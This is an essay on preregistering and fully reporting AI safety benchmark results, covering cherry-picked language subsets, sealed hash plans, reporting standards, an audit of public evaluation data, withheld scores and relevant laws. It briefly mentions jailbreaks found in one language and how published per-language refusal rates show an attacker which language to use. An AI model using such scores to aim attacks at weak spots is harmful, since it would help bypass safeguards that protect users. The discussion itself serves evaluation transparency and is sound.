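Registering a test for a future model does not prevent a team from choosing a subset on which the model is likely to do well. Models have usually been safest in English, so a team that registers an English-only test can already guess that the score will make the model look safer than it is in other languages. The plan would be honest, but the result would still cover only English. A plan should therefore justify leaving out any part of the benchmark.

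### Ways around a plan

The most obvious way to get around registration is to run the benchmark privately, then register only the parts that went well. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need registration more because searching for a good result is so easy, in response to economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to confirm that data collection hasn't begun. Researchers who have already run the benchmark would have to make a false statement that a colleague could expose or a log could disprove, which is riskier than leaving something out.

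Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers ask for small changes to the plan, so that a team that had secretly finished the test would have to run it again. This would work better for a trial than for a benchmark that takes an afternoon to run.

Jessica Hullman acknowledges in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that registration is "still an honor system". She and her colleagues designed a two-part form for machine learning. Before training, researchers specify the data, the accuracy measures and the methods they will compare against. They then specify their own method before they use the test data. Six doctoral students tried the form on the task of predicting depression in teenagers. When asked what they would have done about a disappointing test score, three described steps, such as adjusting the model and testing it again, that could have compromised the result if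 not fully reported. The researchers had explained the form's purpose shortly before asking.

Outsiders could make private runs harder to hide. If a benchmark's makers keep the test split private and run every submitted model themselves, they have a record of every attempt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditors with secure access to non-public information. Such auditors could in principle check a company's own tests by comparing the registered plan with the run logs. The paper acknowledges that the two most demanding levels of audit aren't yet feasible, including the highest, which would rule out serious deception by the company.

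A team could also register many plans and report one. Suppose it files ten plans, each for a different language, and publishes only the best result. If the model is equally safe in all ten, luck will inflate the published score as much as it would without registration. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. These measures help if somebody searches for the other nine plans, but they help less if the team spreads the plans over several registries.

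Some researchers worry that registration will discourage exploration. One of Hullman's students realised that he could hardly have registered his earlier work on how language models behave, because he hadn't known what he was looking for. Much red-teaming also starts without a specific hypothesis. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely if they label the findings as exploratory, and would let them register decision rules, such as switching to harder items if accuracy passes 90%. A tester who finds a jailbreak in Swahili by chance could publish it immediately, then register a test of the same trick on new requests in all ten languages.

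The speed of AI development is a more practical obstacle. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit very short deadlines, and a developer in the last week before a launch has little time for paperwork. Companies can also change a hosted model without changing its name, so Vaccaro asks researchers for the exact version and encourages them to save every input and output. But a developer that releases several models a year could register one standing plan for all of them, with the same tables in every report. It would have to explain any change, such as retiring a benchmark, before it tested the next model. This would take less work than writing a new plan each time and expose omissions that readers now find only by comparing old reports.

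### Sealed plans

A developer may not want to publish its plan before a launch, or may be unable to because the plan describes tests for biological weapons. It can instead publish a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the document. Changing a single comma in the plan changes the hash completely, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed.

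A funding appeal on Manifund, a website for charitable projects, describes a tool of this kind called PRML. Before a test, the evaluator fills in nine fields, including the metric, the dataset and the pass mark. The software computes a hash of these fields, and an independent service timestamps it. Anyone can later check the timestamped receipt offline. The developer says this proves only that the pass mark was set before the test, not that the result is correct.

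A sealed plan also doesn't prove that the evaluator hadn't already run the test. The software can't yet link a plan to evidence from the run that followed, and the developer is seeking $13,000 to add that feature.

Secrecy makes the trick of filing many plans easier. A team could seal 120 plans, one for each set of three languages out of ten, and later open only the one that matched its best scores. Readers would see only a valid receipt. To prevent this, a registry would need to publish how many plans each team has sealed for a given model and benchmark, and require the team to open all of them by a fixed date. Each sealed plan also needs some random text, because there are only 1,023 possible choices of languages, and an outsider who could guess the rest of the plan could otherwise hash every version and find the match.

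### How little evaluators use registration

Few evaluators seem to register their plans publicly. Manifund's page cites a project called Evaluation Cards, which has a field for preregistration in its records of 635 benchmarks. The field was empty in all of them. This may only mean that nobody recorded a plan, and the figure comes from someone with a tool to promote, but there is little sign of registration elsewhere. Carro and colleagues give six worked examples of their protocol, but five are reconstructions based on existing studies and one is hypothetical. They do mention that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration in its own evaluations.

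PRML's developer also read 29 case studies from a Singapore programme that asks companies to publish their pass marks for AI tests. A reader could work out the rule for passing from only three of them. One assurance firm told the developer that its own assessment plans already set the criteria before testing, so some evaluators may be making commitments that outsiders never see.

The developer has set a public test of demand for the tool, which will go into maintenance unless, by February 1, 2027, somebody requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation or pays for a project that uses one. The developer originally set a deadline of December 1, 2026, and a narrower criterion, then changed both and posted a dated correction explaining why.

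## Reporting standards and legal duties

A reporting standard lists what a published report should contain, whether or not the study was preregistered. Several groups have proposed such standards for AI evaluations since 2025, and a few governments now require developers to publish safety information. Hardly any of these rules call for a list of the benchmark parts that authors ran but did not report.

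### Four questions about a subset

CONSORT 2025, the current version of the guideline that COMPare's five journals endorsed, is a useful model from medicine. Researchers who follow it report a result for every planned primary and secondary outcome in each group of patients. They also report important changes made after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes, and give the reasons. If they ran other analyses, such as those of subgroups, they report these too and say which were planned. A safety team that followed an equivalent rule would publish results for every language it tested.

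The closest official counterpart for AI comes from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, that used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the group's first guidance document in July. That document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Canada's innovation department added a companion post on disclosure, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

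Researchers have proposed standards too. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, designed a short summary of a model's test results. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, proposed "Fairness Cards" for tests of bias. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that gathers published results and shows what information is missing. The table compares what each standard asks for:

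| Standard | Name the subset? | Justify the choice? | Break down the results? | List omitted runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 (clinical trials) | Yes | Yes, for changes to the plan | Yes, for every planned outcome | Yes, every analysis performed |
| International Network | Yes, and what the test excludes | Yes | Partly, by measuring component skills separately | Keep a record, but no clear duty to publish it |
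| ISED | Yes, including languages | In general terms | Not specifically | No |
| Dhar and colleagues | Benchmark and languages, but listed separately | No | By benchmark | No |
| Vladimirova and colleagues | Yes, including the kinds of prompt | Explain how prompts were sampled | Yes, by group of people | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | Yes, for each score | No | Where the original source does | No |

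Naming a subset is the easiest of the four to ask for, but the name has to be attached to the score. Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards from developers' published documents. Their card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open model, lists only English, so readers can see how narrow the results are. Their card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages and no safety results. The language list applies to the whole card, and the table of scores has no column for language. If Alibaba had tested refusals only in English, the card would show that score below a list of 63 languages, and many readers would assume it covered them all.

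The Qwen card marks the missing safety results "N.A", which could mean either that nobody ran the tests or that somebody ran them and didn't publish the scores. Readers need to know which to judge whether the reporting was selective.

The international network asks evaluators to justify their choice of subset more fully than the other AI standards do. It says evaluators who divide a benchmark themselves should document the division and explain how they allocated the items. They should also keep the data for adjusting prompts separate from the data for the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, plus a handful for early exploration.

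This protects against tuning on the test items, but it also creates new subsets. It would leave 80 to 120 of HarmBench's 400 text items for the final score. With a true refusal rate of 90%, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for all 400. Two evaluators who followed the advice could draw different items and publish scores several points apart for the same model. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. Evaluators can avoid drawing different items by using a benchmark's official split where one exists.

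An experiment by Vladimirova and colleagues shows why results need to be broken down. They used four kinds of prompt to have an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They counted how often the answers contained stereotyped words and took 5% as the level at which a typical audit would flag the model. All four groups were above 5% when the model continued a story, but none were when it wrote a personnel memo. An evaluator who used only one kind of prompt could have accurately reported a problem for every group or for none. The researchers warn that this freedom to choose prompts invites cherry-picking, whether deliberate or not. The cards they propose would therefore state which kinds of prompt the evaluators used, set a minimum amount of testing for each group, and give refusal rates by group.

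Only CONSORT clearly requires authors to publish what they ran but might prefer to leave out. The international network wants evaluators to keep complete logs, label each run as debugging, development or final, and record the settings they discarded. These records would show if a team had tested ten languages and published only the best, but only to people allowed to read them. The network also calls preregistration best practice, though only in its glossary.

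Its guidance has a serious gap for safety research, because it excludes refusal testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Its advice would suit a multilingual test of harmful requests very well, but such a test is formally out of scope.

Other standards are narrower or unfinished. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts. It includes worked examples and a three-page template, but so far it covers only chemical and biological tests. The US government's draft, NIST AI 800-2, has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. In July, the international network's guidance still linked to that first draft. Compliance will be voluntary even after the document is final.

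Developers have also started to publish advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Such a claim depends on running both models on the same parts of the same tests, so readers need to know which parts were used. Anthropic's own reports have sometimes made this hard to tell, as with its tests on simulated networks.

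### A full address for every score

Reuel and colleagues argue that most reports treat a result as three facts: the model, the benchmark's name and the score. That hides the benchmark's internal structure, which ten of the people they interviewed also raised. Their website instead gives every score a path with five levels:

1. **Family:** a group of related benchmarks.
2. **Composite:** a published index that combines several benchmarks, if the score comes from one.
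3. **Benchmark:** a particular dataset with a scoring method.
4. **Split:** a part of the benchmark.
5. **Metric:** the scoring rule.

For example, a report might list a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The full path shows that the score is accuracy on the advanced problems in MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, as published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Someone with a different score for GPT-5 "on MATH" can then check whether the two scores measure the same thing.

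The same method would improve many safety papers. The "WMDP-Avg." that covers biology and cybersecurity would have one path for each subject, showing readers that there was none for chemistry. "Split" here includes any subcategory, such as a language or a kind of harm. But the path has only one level for splits, while many safety benchmarks are divided in several ways at once. A refusal rate for fraud in Telugu on the hidden test set would need a combined label, which the website would have to make the same for everyone.

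Also, only published scores have a path. To find the missing ones, a reader needs to compare the published scores with a list of all the benchmark's splits. The website collects descriptions of benchmarks and could perhaps make that comparison automatically, but Reuel and colleagues don't report how many splits are missing.

The website checks whether a result comes with the settings needed to repeat it, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether different sources agree. It shows readers the gaps without grading anyone. One version gives researchers the technical details, and another gives policymakers short explanations, such as a note that nobody documented how the model was prompted. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present well-filled cards as proof of good testing, even though a complete card can describe a poor test.

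### What the Evaluation Cards audit measured

By June 4, 2026, the website held about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues used them to audit public reporting. Some of their figures make reporting look worse than it is, because they partly reflect how the website gathers its data.

At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The missing setting was usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

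The figure for documentation is less informative. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled in, or three out of 28. The website takes most of its descriptions from cards written by software, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. In the sample page for GPT-5, benchmarks with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The low median therefore mostly shows that two-thirds of the benchmarks had no card yet, though their original papers may describe them well.

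The preregistration field is empty for every benchmark, but this needs similar caution. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left decisions made before a run to other systems, such as PREP-Eval, which they hope to link to later. Their website wasn't built to find plans, so it could easily have missed some. Their own literature review, for instance, was preregistered.

Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one organization each, which leaves about 900 pairs with more than one source. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, they disagreed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). The paper also reports disagreement in just 7.2% of the pairs with more than one source, or about 65 pairs. It treats the two rates as equivalent, but they have very different denominators. In most of the 900 pairs, the sources probably had no metric in common, so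 no disagreement could have been found.

Scores can disagree for many reasons besides the choice of subset. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error. If two laboratories test the same model on different sets of 100 prompts, and its true refusal rate is 90%, chance alone would put their scores more than five points apart about one time in five. Some gaps are far too large for sampling error to explain. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, one organization gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

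In the audit, developers were the only source for 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. The low safety figure may not be reassuring, because the collection draws heavily on independent test suites and public leaderboards. The figure will be low if developers publish few safety results, or publish them in documents that the website doesn't collect. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that results nobody contributed are absent and may differ systematically from the rest.

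### Disclosing that a withheld result exists

A good standard has to allow for omissions that protect the public. ISED lists three things evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous test questions, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test items that developers could use for training. Instead of publishing the questions, evaluators can describe how they made and checked the dataset, and perhaps include harmless invented examples. ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the model.

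A developer could withhold a score for any of these reasons and still disclose that the test took place. The report could include a row for every category, marked as published, withheld, failed or not run. A withheld row might read "chemical weapons, 200 requests, score withheld for security, full results given to the UK AI Security Institute". Readers would then know which score is missing and who has it, and the developer would find it harder to omit a bad result and later claim it was withheld for security.

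Scores need to be considered separately from the questions. A refusal rate for chemical weapons requests does not reveal how to make a weapon. But if a model refuses 95% of requests in most languages and 55% in Telugu, an attacker who reads those scores learns which language to use. One compromise would be to delay publishing the Telugu score until the developer has fixed the weakness, and to announce the date by which it will appear.

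Developers also have to be careful that averages don't reveal a score they are withholding. Suppose a benchmark has five equal categories, and a report gives an overall refusal rate of 90% and an average of 94% for four of them. Readers can work out that the fifth scored 74%, because 5 × 90 − 4 × 94 = 74. To keep that score secret, the developer would have to leave it out of the overall average too, and say so. Readers could then calculate only that the average for all five categories lies between 75.2% and 95.2%.

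ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, but they don't help with this kind of gap. An interval for English questions gives no information about performance in Telugu, and it may make the result look more complete than it is.

Readers can trust a withheld result more when an independent group has seen it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR could in principle check whether a published average is typical of the scores behind it. Its earlier review of Anthropic's risk report showed the value of seeing withheld examples, which lowered METR's opinion of the company's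 monitoring. Because commercial sensitivity is a much broader excuse than public danger, an outside evaluator should state which one justified each omission.

### What the laws require

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires developers to publish complete benchmark results. They ask for summaries, and mostly about catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating model reports. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the languages the model supports, but it doesn't have to say which languages it tested. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident,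 so these summaries will rarely have to include refusal rates for privacy or ordinary fraud. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Two other parts of the law apply more directly to selective reporting. The first forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer tested a model's help with biological weapons in ten languages and published only the safest result, a prosecutor could argue that the report was misleading even though every number in it was correct. That would be hard to prove without internal records. The second lets a developer remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five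 years. This resembles the "withheld" row described above, but it applies to documents that the law requires, and a summary may never have included a row for each language.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. They also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither document is a set of test results. Before New York amended its act to follow California's more closely, it also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. An investigator, though not the public, could have used such a record to find an omitted language. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law adds a new requirement for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could compare a company's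 published scores with its run logs, if they treat that as part of their job.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Most of the detail is in a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, but they publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to deal with serious risks. The code does not require either document to cover every language or category.

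The code does set a quality standard that a misleading subset could fail. The international network points out that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test. An English-only test would be weak evidence that a model is safe across Europe, where the EU alone has 24 official languages. The AI Office could reasonably ask for results in the other languages on those grounds, but only if it noticed they were missing.

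### Whether checklists change behaviour

Evidence from other fields suggests that reporting standards don't work well when nobody enforces them. COMPare found discrepancies in most of the trials it checked, although all five journals had endorsed CONSORT. COMPare had no comparison group of journals that hadn't endorsed CONSORT, so endorsement may have improved reporting somewhat, but it clearly left most of the problem unsolved.

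*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) tested whether a checklist improves reporting in animal research. The journal *PLOS ONE* randomly chose manuscripts and asked their authors to complete a standard checklist at submission. None of the 762 manuscripts accepted in the trial complied fully with the guidelines, with or without the request. The request clearly improved only one item, the description of how the animals were kept. The journal didn't make acceptance depend on the answers, so a stricter editor might get better results.

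No comparable trial seems to exist for AI evaluations. Reuel and colleagues write that researchers have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, which repeat information already in model reports and take effort to complete. They use software to extract the information instead. The jump from 11% to 93% on the GPT-5 page shows how much documentation this can recover without any work by the authors. But software can extract only published information, so it would miss a language that an author tested but did not report.

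The record of which parts of a benchmark were run has to come from the test itself. The programs that evaluators use to run benchmarks already log every answer, and they could print a table of all languages and categories by default, with a blank row for each part that wasn't run. An author could still delete rows, but would have to do so deliberately, whereas now an author can leave out a language such as Telugu by not mentioning it. A journal or regulator could then ask for the original table, which would be much quicker to check than a trial protocol.

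Readers can also ask developers about gaps in a report, such as whether they tested a language that is missing from the results. Dhar and colleagues want every report to name a team that handles challenges, and to include a form for submitting them and a timetable for replies. Some developers would ignore the question, as some medical journals ignored COMPare's letters, but a false answer would be a worse offence than an omission. In California, a false answer about catastrophic risk could also be illegal.
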